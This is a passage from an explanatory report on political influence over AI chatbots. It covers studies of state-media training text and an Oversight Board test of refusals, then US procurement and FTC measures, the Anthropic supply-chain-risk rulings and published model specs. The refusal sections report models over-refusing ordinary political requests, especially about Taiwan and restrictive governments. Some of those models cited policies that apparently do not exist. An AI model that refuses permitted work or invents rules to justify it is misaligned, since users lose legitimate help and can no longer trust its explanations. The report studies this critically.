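| 6 | Compared answers about 37 countries in the local language and in English | Local-language answers were more favourable where the press was less free | Correlational |

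The first study used about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought. The share of matching documents was far higher in political text, reaching 24% for one search term. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the material.

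*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the same researchers, reports that state-produced news is 41 times as common in the collection as Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure compares documents that match state text with documents hosted on Wikipedia itself. When the researchers looked for copied passages from both, the ratio was still 12 to 1.

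The training experiment is the strongest evidence that such text can change a model's answers. The researchers started with Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model trained on very little Chinese text. They trained one version on news scripted by the state, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media about similar topics, and another on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave every version the same training in following English instructions. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

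When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. A version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy". The version trained on web pages still called China an autocratic state.

All three kinds of text made the model more favourable to the government, so some of the effect may come from Chinese writing in general. But scripted news had a larger effect than other news on similar topics, which suggests the state's own wording matters. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and more weakly to other languages.

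The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on commercial models. Waight and colleagues trained the Llama model on the state's articles last, and later training data tends to influence a model more. They got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1, but they acknowledge that they don't know how closely their method resembles the way companies train models.

They therefore looked for signs of the same effect in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, after the researchers had translated each pair into a single language to hide the original language. For questions about China, the assistants picked the Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they picked it 52.8% of the time, close to chance. With AI models as judges, the figure for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2%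 for Claude Opus. In an example Tang gives, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on how one defines "democracy".

These audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not why. People who write in Chinese might write more favourably about China even with a free press. The 37-country comparison helps because it covers many cultures. Each country is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language, so its own media probably supply much of the text in that language about its politics. In countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were about as favourable as answers in English, or slightly less so.

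Countries with an unfree press differ from the rest in many other ways, and a correlation across 37 countries can't rule all of those out. The researchers checked some alternative explanations and found that the pattern remained when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison. It did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same local languages. A later test with GPT-5.5 and 38 countries found the same pattern.

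Together, the six studies are good evidence that state media has some effect on American models, but they don't show how large the effect is. Good Authority reports no evidence that governments have tried to influence the models on purpose, though the researchers expect them to try. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded when the Associated Press asked for comment.

This influence is harder to notice than the refusals of Chinese models, because the user gets a fluent answer instead of an apology. It also isn't censorship by the AI company under either of the earlier definitions. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School who didn't work on any of these studies, suggested to the Associated Press that developers stop counting thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent sources.

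### Ten models and ten countries

The Oversight Board asked whether laws against political criticism affect what models write for people elsewhere. In March 2026, it tested ten models from six developers on five places that punish criticism of their rulers (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It made seven kinds of request about each of four targets per place, such as the leader and the government as a whole, and collected 13,524 usable answers.

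Two of the requests asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, gives the figure for China as 45%. The results varied widely between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
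| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The averages for all ten models imply that the other two, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, refused roughly two-thirds of the requests about restrictive places and more than 40% of the rest.

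DeepSeek's models stood out when the Board asked for opinions about China's leaders and institutions. DeepSeek-V3 gave a favourable answer every time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 84% of the time. They don't stand out in this table, because the test it reports covered criticism of five restrictive governments, not just China's.

The study's design limits what it can show. The Board chose the ten places itself, asked only in English and turned off the cloud services' extra safety filters. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, it estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. The 95% range is 2.8 to 27, so the gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

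Meta funds the Board through a trust that Meta cannot control, and one of the tested models was Meta's Llama 4. The Board says Meta had no role in the research, and it published an unflattering result for that model. Apart from its ties to Meta, the Board has an interest in the subject because it wants its approach to human rights to influence how companies build AI.

### Training text, caution or legal risk

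The Board could not identify the cause, but it mentions the training text, post-training and companies' worries about legal risk as possibilities. Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the study, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that many of the effects could come from careless development rather than deliberate censorship. The Board's results give some reason to prefer one explanation over another.

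Training text alone can't explain the gap. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash probably learned from much of the same text, but Pro had a gap of 29 points and Flash had none. The Board also asked its questions in English, where Waight and colleagues found that Chinese state media had less influence.

Caution learned in post-training fits more of the evidence. Models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, and flyers are more likely to lead to an arrest. They refused to give opinions about restrictive and permissive governments equally often (41%), so they weren't simply avoiding the subject of restrictive ones. When models answered that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. Llama 4 often advised against protesting a restrictive government but never advised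 supporting one, which looks more like caution about the user's safety than sympathy for the regime.

The models' explanations are weak evidence, though. Caution about danger can't easily explain the results for Taiwan, where people can safely protest against the president. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan and 47.5% of such requests about the other permissive places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% and 7.5%, respectively. Both models may have learned from text, or from annotators, that anything about Taiwan is sensitive.

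Some evidence also supports legal risk as an explanation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that it could not violate Thailand's laws against insulting the king, and it refused every flyer against the king of Cambodia. Yet it wrote all five flyers against President Erdoğan, although Turkey also prosecutes people for insulting its rulers. Taiwan again doesn't fit, because it doesn't enforce any such law. If legal risk did affect the responses, the model was loosely associating certain rulers with trouble rather than carefully applying the law that governed the user.

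So caution probably explains much of the gap, with the training text contributing in some models. The Board also thinks the more consistent refusals are more likely to come from alignment than from weak associations in the text. If so, the gap could arise without anyone at these companies wanting to protect Xi Jinping. A model that tries to keep users out of danger will write fewer flyers against the rulers who punish their critics most harshly, which is a perverse result for a safety measure, particularly when the user is in Australia.

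Researchers could test this. One way is to make the same requests of an Olmo model from each stage of training. Another is to invent a country and tell the model about its king, changing one detail at a time. In one version the country has a law against insulting the king but never enforces it, and in another it has no such law but his supporters beat up protesters. A researcher could also tell the model that the user lives in Brisbane and will hand out the flyers there. Each explanation predicts different results:

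| Test | If training text is the cause | If caution is the cause | If legal risk is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the stages of training | The gap appears in the base model | The gap appears in post-training | The gap appears in post-training |
| Invent a country | Little difference between the versions | The violence raises refusals | The unenforced law raises refusals |
| Put the user in Brisbane | Little change | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals, if the model considers whose law applies |

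The tests wouldn't separate the explanations perfectly. A model may have learned from news reports that laws against insulting kings are dangerous, so the invented law could also make it cautious. Base models don't refuse requests the way chatbots do, so researchers would have to measure how readily they continue a critical flyer. But about 1,000 requests for each version would be enough to detect a ten-point gap, and the study would cost far less than training a model.

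### What the Board asks of companies

Even a perfect test of a model's answers couldn't show whether a government had asked for a restriction, because a model trained to meet an official's request could behave exactly like one trained by a cautious engineer. The Board therefore wants companies to publish the government requests that affect their models, along with their policy for demands that conflict with human rights law. It also wants them to check for these effects at each stage of development and share what they learn with the firms that build on their models.

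Google, Meta and X publish information about government requests, and since 2024 Meta has told users when it removes a post because of one. A social media platform can also hide a post in Thailand and leave it visible everywhere else. An AI developer could similarly filter a model's answers by the user's location, but a refusal learned in training applies wherever the model is used.

The Board also wants models to tell users when a law or government has influenced an answer, and to name the country. That would work for rules a company has written down. It would be much harder for refusals a model learned by accident, because the company may not know the cause either, and a guess would be no more reliable than the models' own explanations.

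## United States government action against "ideological" AI

The United States, unlike China, does not require companies to get government approval before releasing a public chatbot. The Trump administration first acted against what it calls "woke AI" by setting conditions on what federal agencies may buy, and in 2026 it began to act as a regulator as well. It also tried to exclude Anthropic from defence work. President Trump called the company "woke", but the dispute was over weapons and surveillance.

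| Measure | Date | Whom it binds | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 | 23 July 2025 | Federal agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers | LLMs that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral |
| Budget office memo M-26-04 | 11 December 2025 | The same | Documents from suppliers, and contract terms that enforce the order |
| Executive Order 14365 | 11 December 2025 | Federal agencies | Action against state AI laws, including a policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
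| FTC's proposed policy statement | 1 July 2026 | Nobody directly; it describes how the FTC would apply existing law to AI companies | No undisclosed steering of answers |
| Two "supply chain risk" designations | March 2026 | The Defense Department and its contractors | Removal of Anthropic's products |

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

Executive Order 14319, reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), allows agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output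 "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

That exception is broad. It allows a model to write a speech in favour of reparations for a civil servant who asks for one, because he prompted the judgment himself. A company can apparently give its model a political outlook if users can easily find out about it, since under the order the budget office must let suppliers comply by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Gab could argue that Arya qualifies because the company advertises the model's conservative principles, although the order also calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Users could read the February 2025 instruction that protected Elon Musk and Trump from Grok's criticism, so it might meet the order's neutrality requirement but fail its truth-seeking requirement.

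The word "intentionally" narrows the order further. If much of the leftward lean in leading models comes from training text that nobody selected for its politics, a model could lean left on most policy questions without breaking the second principle.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection against answers that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The order's main example is plainly Gemini's pictures of people, whose errors it blames on a model "trained to prioritize DEI requirements". Google never said whether its diversity tuning involved training. Another example is a model that said a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. These were real failures, but a few striking examples can't establish how often models fail or in which direction.

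The order's definition of DEI is harder to defend as neutral. It includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which would be wrong under anyone's politics. But it also includes "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, which social scientists study and debate using data. If an economist at a housing agency asked a model why Black applicants are refused mortgages more often, a truthful answer would describe the research on discrimination as well as the research on income and credit history. Describing the discrimination research would use a concept on the list. The order names no ideology associated with the right. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

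### What suppliers must document

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published its instructions to agencies three weeks after the order's deadline. The memo, Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It covers any LLM an agency procures, except for national security systems, where it only encourages agencies to apply the principles. It also excludes AI that a contractor happens to use for its own paperwork. For free open-source models, agencies need only check that the model fits the principles.

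Every supplier of an LLM must provide four things:

- its policy on acceptable use
- a summary document on the model, the system or the data, covering training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Large developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more assurance, for example about a chatbot that will answer the public, can ask about nearly every stage at which a company shapes a model. It can ask about training steps that affect accuracy, system prompts, the kinds of output that filters restrict, and the results of bias tests, such as those using matched political prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published bias evaluations by then.

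An agency can also ask which changes a developer made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, such as those of China, the European Union or Colorado. The answers would reveal some of the government influence on models that the Oversight Board wants companies to disclose. But the question doesn't cover changes made to satisfy the federal government, which a federal agency is unlikely to ask about and which American users might most want to know about.

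New contracts must make compliance a condition of payment. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the executive order the supplier then pays for removing the model. OMB told agencies to update their procurement policies by 11 March 2026 and to give their staff a way to report violations. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The memo sets no passing score. GPT-5 scored 89% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, and an official could treat that as good enough or as proof of bias. The vagueness is defensible, because the order told OMB to avoid over-prescription and an official scale of political balance would be worse. But it gives the official a lot of discretion, and a supplier with a large contract at stake has reason to please that official even where the memo doesn't require it. The supplier's right to correct a problem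 before losing the contract limits this risk.

If a company trains one model for everybody, the changes it makes to meet federal buying rules also affect the public. Companies can avoid this by building separate models for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov for national security agencies, but a smaller developer might not be able to afford it.

### The FTC's deception argument

The executive order of July 2025 acknowledged that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". Less than a year later, the FTC, which enforces consumer-protection law, proposed an approach that would come close to such regulation.

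The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. As Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) explains, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, and if it matters to that consumer's decision. The FTC would apply this test to how companies train their models. Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

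1. Companies sell AI systems as tools for solving problems. They therefore represent, openly or by implication, that the systems give the best answers the technology allows.
2. Consumers rely on that. One developer found that they accept answers without checking them more than 90% of the time.
3. Consumers can therefore reasonably expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise.
4. A company that deliberately steers answers towards some other goal, without saying so, probably deceives them, whatever its motive.

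The FTC's example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort facts in order to correct "historical injustices". The FTC doesn't count mistakes caused by the limits of the technology. It also doesn't object to companies restricting help with cyberattacks or blocking content that the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect, such as child pornography.

The last step is persuasive for the FTC's own example, because secretly altering facts for political reasons does deceive people. The rule would apply to either political side, so the hidden line in Grok's July 2025 prompt about not being afraid to offend the politically correct would be as open to question as Google's diversity tuning. The second step is weaker. People who don't check an answer may trust it or may not care much whether it is right, and the 90% figure doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

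The bigger difficulty is that so much counts as steering. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) lists avoiding controversial topics and limiting legal exposure among the goals the FTC has in mind. Those goals probably explain much ordinary over-refusal, including ChatGPT's refusal in 2024 to tell people how to vote. Sending a suicidal user to a helpline instead of answering a factual question about drug doses also departs from what the user asked for. A company would have to disclose this or argue that users expect it.

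Like the procurement order, the proposal depends on deliberate design. In the example about postal ballots, training almost eliminated the less popular answer, though no one had decided to hide it. It is hard to say whether the company steered its model, or at what point noticing the result and leaving it alone would count as steering.

Disclosure is a defence, but the FTC sets a high standard for it. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough, and a notice shown once and then hidden probably isn't either. The company must clearly "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer possible". The more the steering would surprise users, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. A published behaviour document might therefore be "readily accessible" enough for a government contract and still fail to protect the same company from the FTC. Many developers would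 also deny that they had anything to disclose, because they think a cautious or balanced answer is the best one.

Businesses that adapt someone else's model could be liable too, according to Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026). The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the proposal, and the FTC (2026) took comments until 31 July. Even a final policy statement creates no new legal duties by itself. The statement was still a proposal in early August, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw it.

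### The claim against Colorado

The proposal also targets state AI laws. Moriarty (2026) recounts in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. Trump then tried to achieve a result similar to the ban's with Executive Order 14365. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", but the FTC took more than six months.

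The order singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination". The FTC reads this as a duty to avoid output that might lead to disparate impacts, meaning worse results for one group even if nobody intended them. In the FTC's view, a company that altered its model to comply would be deceiving users about the model's accuracy. The FTC therefore calls such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

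A firm might use software that ranks job applicants by how closely they resemble people it hired before. If past managers favoured men, a model that accurately predicts their choices will also favour men. Adjusting the model to reduce that preference makes it worse at predicting the managers' choices, but perhaps better at predicting who will do the job well. Whether the adjustment distorts the truth depends on which of these the software is supposed to predict, and the employer, the applicant and the state may disagree about that.

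Even if the FTC is right about deception, preemption doesn't clearly follow. Under the FTC's own theory, a company can avoid deceiving users by telling them what it has done. A developer could therefore adjust its model to comply with Colorado's law and tell users about the adjustment to satisfy the FTC, and the two laws would not conflict. Moriarty finds no serious argument for preemption in the statement and points out that the original Colorado law never expressly required companies to embed ideological bias.

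By July 2026, the dispute was partly over rules that Colorado had already repealed. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state's replacement law uses existing civil rights laws as its standard. Moriarty also finds it ironic that an administration trying to free AI companies from regulation had produced a "fairly aggressive" theory for regulating them.

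### What Anthropic refused

Trump's language leads people to confuse the Anthropic dispute with these measures. On 27 February 2026 he wrote that the country would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights, and ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what happened before then.

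The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, the same month Trump signed the order against woke AI. In August, Anthropic and the agency that handles much federal purchasing announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the argument over permitted uses, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance.

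In autumn 2025 the department demanded access to Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose human targets on its own, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the department did with the model.

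On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the government exclude it from defence contracts, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump published his post on the day of the deadline, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

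In this case, "woke" meant a company that would not accept a customer's terms. In a four-page memo, the government later justified its action by its lack of trust in Anthropic, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". OMB's neutrality rules do not apply to national security systems.

The case includes one complaint about Claude's answers. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested that the CDC was unhappy with the result or suspected bad faith.

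One question is whether a supplier may limit what the military does with its product. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues against Anthropic on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks that a supplier of critical military technology creates dangerous uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. This concern is reasonable, because an officer needs to know beforehand what a system will do. It is also a good reason to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

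The other question is whether the government may punish a company for arguing with it in public. The two courts that heard Anthropic's challenges reached different results on this, partly because they applied different statutes.

### Two rulings on one company

Anthropic sued in California over one designation and in Washington over the other. When the California judge, Rita Lin, first paused the ban in March, she wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

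AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* explains that a company claiming retaliation has to show that its protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the government's decision to harm it. On 27 August, Lin ruled that Anthropic had shown this. Much of her evidence was the government's own conduct. Days before calling Anthropic a danger to national security, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security. His department kept negotiating after the ban and wrote "we are very close here". By August, officials were discussing work with the company on its newer Mythos model. Lin thought that nobody who feared sabotage would behave like this, and concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". She also found that the government had denied the company a fair process and misread the statute, which applies only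 to an adversary who might commit sabotage or subversion.

The other designation used a statute with looser wording. It covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating it, even without bad intent, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the law's application depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

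As evidence, the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the CDC, and Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would break its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found the department could reasonably fear a refusal in the middle of an operation. The dissenting judge thought that this statute also required malicious intent.

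The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim. The government had by then dropped its argument that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court was satisfied that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Developers train all leading chatbots to refuse some requests, so on this reading of "manipulate", any of these developers could be a supply chain risk if an official reasonably judged the restrictions dangerous. The ruling treats the ordinary work of alignment as interference with a product that the customer might need to behave differently, though it doesn't say that alignment is censorship. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could use the same power against other American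 companies whose restrictions conflict with its requirements.

Both rulings stand for now. Lin's injunction blocks one designation. The other designation lets the Defense Department remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

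Seventeen former national security officials supported the request in a brief. They argue, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, that no company can promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes" invites a designation. Several of them, including two former national security advisers, served in Democratic administrations, but Anthropic has also had support from groups with no obvious loyalty to it. FIRE, which had published the attack on "Preemptive Safetyism", joined EFF and the libertarian Cato Institute in a brief supporting the company. Someone who thinks a chatbot refuses far too much can still oppose the government punishing its maker for criticising officials.

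### Buying speech and regulating it

The First Amendment restrains the government much less when it buys something than when it makes rules for everyone. When a public school chooses one history textbook over another, it is judging content, and often politics, but people can still publish and read the rejected book. Supporters of the procurement order rely on this distinction, arguing that taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for a model that distorts facts and that no company has a right to a federal contract. It is hard to see a constitutional objection to an agency simply preferring a model that gives more balanced answers.

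The government's freedom to choose what it buys has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required American groups to adopt a policy against prostitution if they used federal money to fight AIDS abroad, because the condition applied beyond the work the government was paying for. By the same logic, an agency could probably require a neutral system prompt for its own chatbot, but not changes to the version the supplier sells to the public. As written, the order and the OMB memo stay within that limit. Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with Anthropic went well beyond it, and Lin set the ban aside while confirming that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

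The speech at issue in her ruling was Anthropic's own criticism of the government's views on military AI, including Amodei's essays and interviews. That criticism would be protected speech whether or not a chatbot's answers are, so she didn't have to decide that question.

Informal pressure is harder to judge because it may leave no public order to challenge. In 2024, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties to suppress views they dislike. Republicans say the Biden administration did something similar to AI companies, and in March 2025 Representative Jim Jordan wrote to 16 technology companies asking for their communications with that administration about AI. His request does not establish that any coercion took place. Good evidence would be a demand from an official, an accompanying threat, and a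 later change to a model. The same standard should apply to both administrations. In Anthropic's case, the demand and the threat are in the court record, although the company refused to comply.

Because the FTC is a regulator, it has the least legal freedom to act. It can punish misleading advertising, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, and supporters can fairly say that consumers deserve to know when a company has given its product an ideological slant. But in a 2024 case about state social media laws, the Supreme Court wrote that a government may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) objects that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth".

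Their objection is weak in the case of the Black Vikings, because nobody disputes what Vikings looked like, but it is much stronger on the question of how many genders there are, to which Grok gave two different answers within three days. The FTC would need an official view of which answer was accurate before it could call either one a distortion, and its commissioners answer to a president who already has an official view. The FTC could avoid some of this problem by suing only when a company's own documents show that it knew an answer was less accurate and trained the model to give it anyway. That would catch real deception by any company, but very few of the lopsided answers people complain about.

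## Published rules, public input and a choice of models

Even if courts stopped every official from pressuring AI companies, the companies' staff would still decide how a chatbot answers a question about the death penalty. Alignment researchers offer several remedies. A company can publish its rules, ask the public to help write them, or build a model that represents more than one set of values, and users can choose among models with different rules. Companies and researchers have tried all of these, but each leaves the company with a good deal of power.

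### Rules that anyone can read

OpenAI published the first edition of its Model Spec in May 2024, partly as guidelines for the people who train its models. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists defaults such as "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The February 2025 edition went further towards what civil libertarians want. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised freedom to "explore, debate, and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions". Under the rules listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, the model should present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion, and no topic is off limits unless a safety rule covers it. One safety rule forbids helping with the targeted manipulation of political views.

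OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) ranks instructions at five levels. Root rules come from OpenAI and rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system rules come next, followed by instructions from developers who build on the model, then instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and the model can drop them if the context suggests it should.

Objectivity is a user-level default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can change such defaults, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". The model should therefore write a speech in favour of the death penalty if a user asks for one, but give a user who merely sounds conservative the same balanced answer as anyone else. The October 2026 edition keeps this rule. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports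 that the model must not adopt a viewpoint just because it thinks the user wants to hear it. The Princeton researchers found similar behaviour around the 2026 midterms, when ChatGPT's memory moved its answers slightly towards each user's own party.

| Edition | Changes that bear on the dispute |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | More emphasis on intellectual freedom |
| September 2025 | Root rules placed above all others; partial answers preferred to flat refusals; some wording changed after public input |
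| October and December 2025 | New guidance on mental health, emotional reliance and teenagers |
| August 2026 | Clearer guidance on questions with false or unsupported premises |
| October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values; most style rules removed |

According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI wants five values to guide its models where instructions run out: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the new edition with the old one and found the basic commitments and the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. That is a weakness for political questions, which tend to be difficult.

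Anthropic's constitution, which the company rewrote in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on ranked rules. The two companies ask for similar behaviour on politics. Anthropic wants Claude to act rather like a mediator or a civil servant, giving balanced information on contested questions, using neutral wording and showing some reticence about its own opinions. Claude should still state plainly what the evidence clearly shows. Anthropic also tells Claude that refusing too much has real downsides and isn't automatically safe.

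### What publication achieves

Published rules can help a user tell whether a refusal is a fault or a policy. ChatGPT refused to "strengthen a political endorsement" of JD Vance for Erica Knight. This looked like a fault under OpenAI's rules, because she had explicitly asked for a favourable post and, as far as anyone knows, wasn't trying to manipulate particular voters. Published rules can also help users check the explanations a model gives. In the Oversight Board's test, some models cited policies that apparently don't exist.

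A user can quote a published rule but can't make OpenAI enforce or change it. OpenAI says that any employee may propose changes, that dozens have contributed text, and that people from many departments approve the result, but all these people work for OpenAI.

The document also reflects the company's interests. One of three goals in the 2025 edition's introduction is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". In March 2026, the company explained that the introduction should help resolve ambiguity about how to apply the rules. OpenAI's reputation can therefore count as a reason for caution when a rule about political content is unclear, as critics had long suspected. OpenAI deserves credit for putting this in writing.

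OpenAI has a good argument for writing detailed rules. If a model's only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate which content it should refuse, and the decision would be left to the model. OpenAI also doesn't want models to ignore instructions whenever doing so seems likely to benefit society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". These arguments support having a public document and a ranking of instructions, but they don't show that OpenAI should have the final say over either.

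Outsiders can test some of what the companies promise. In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios meant to cover as much of the Model Spec as possible. By OpenAI's own measurements, newer models comply more often, though it says a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. Independent testers also have to decide what counts as compliance, and the AI judges in Zhang and colleagues' study often disagreed about that.

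CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the latest edition of its guidelines. The company usually writes the rules for behaviour it expects to achieve within about three months. Training can also miss unusual situations, and a model can learn to give the right answer for the wrong reason. These explanations are believable, but they let OpenAI respond to almost any example of a model breaking the rules by saying that training hasn't caught up.

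OpenAI says that it will never use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. That would forbid an instruction like the one that protected Elon Musk and Donald Trump from Grok's criticism. But the promise covers only OpenAI's own products, and it is harder to test than some promises because users often can't see the system messages. A company could also produce the same slant through training.

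The 2025 edition also lets OpenAI override objectivity when adapting a model to a particular country, but only to comply with local law. OpenAI promises ChatGPT users more transparency when local laws significantly change the model's behaviour, but only encourages other firms that build on its models to do the same. The notice the Oversight Board wants with each affected answer would be much more useful to someone whose request for a flyer had just failed.

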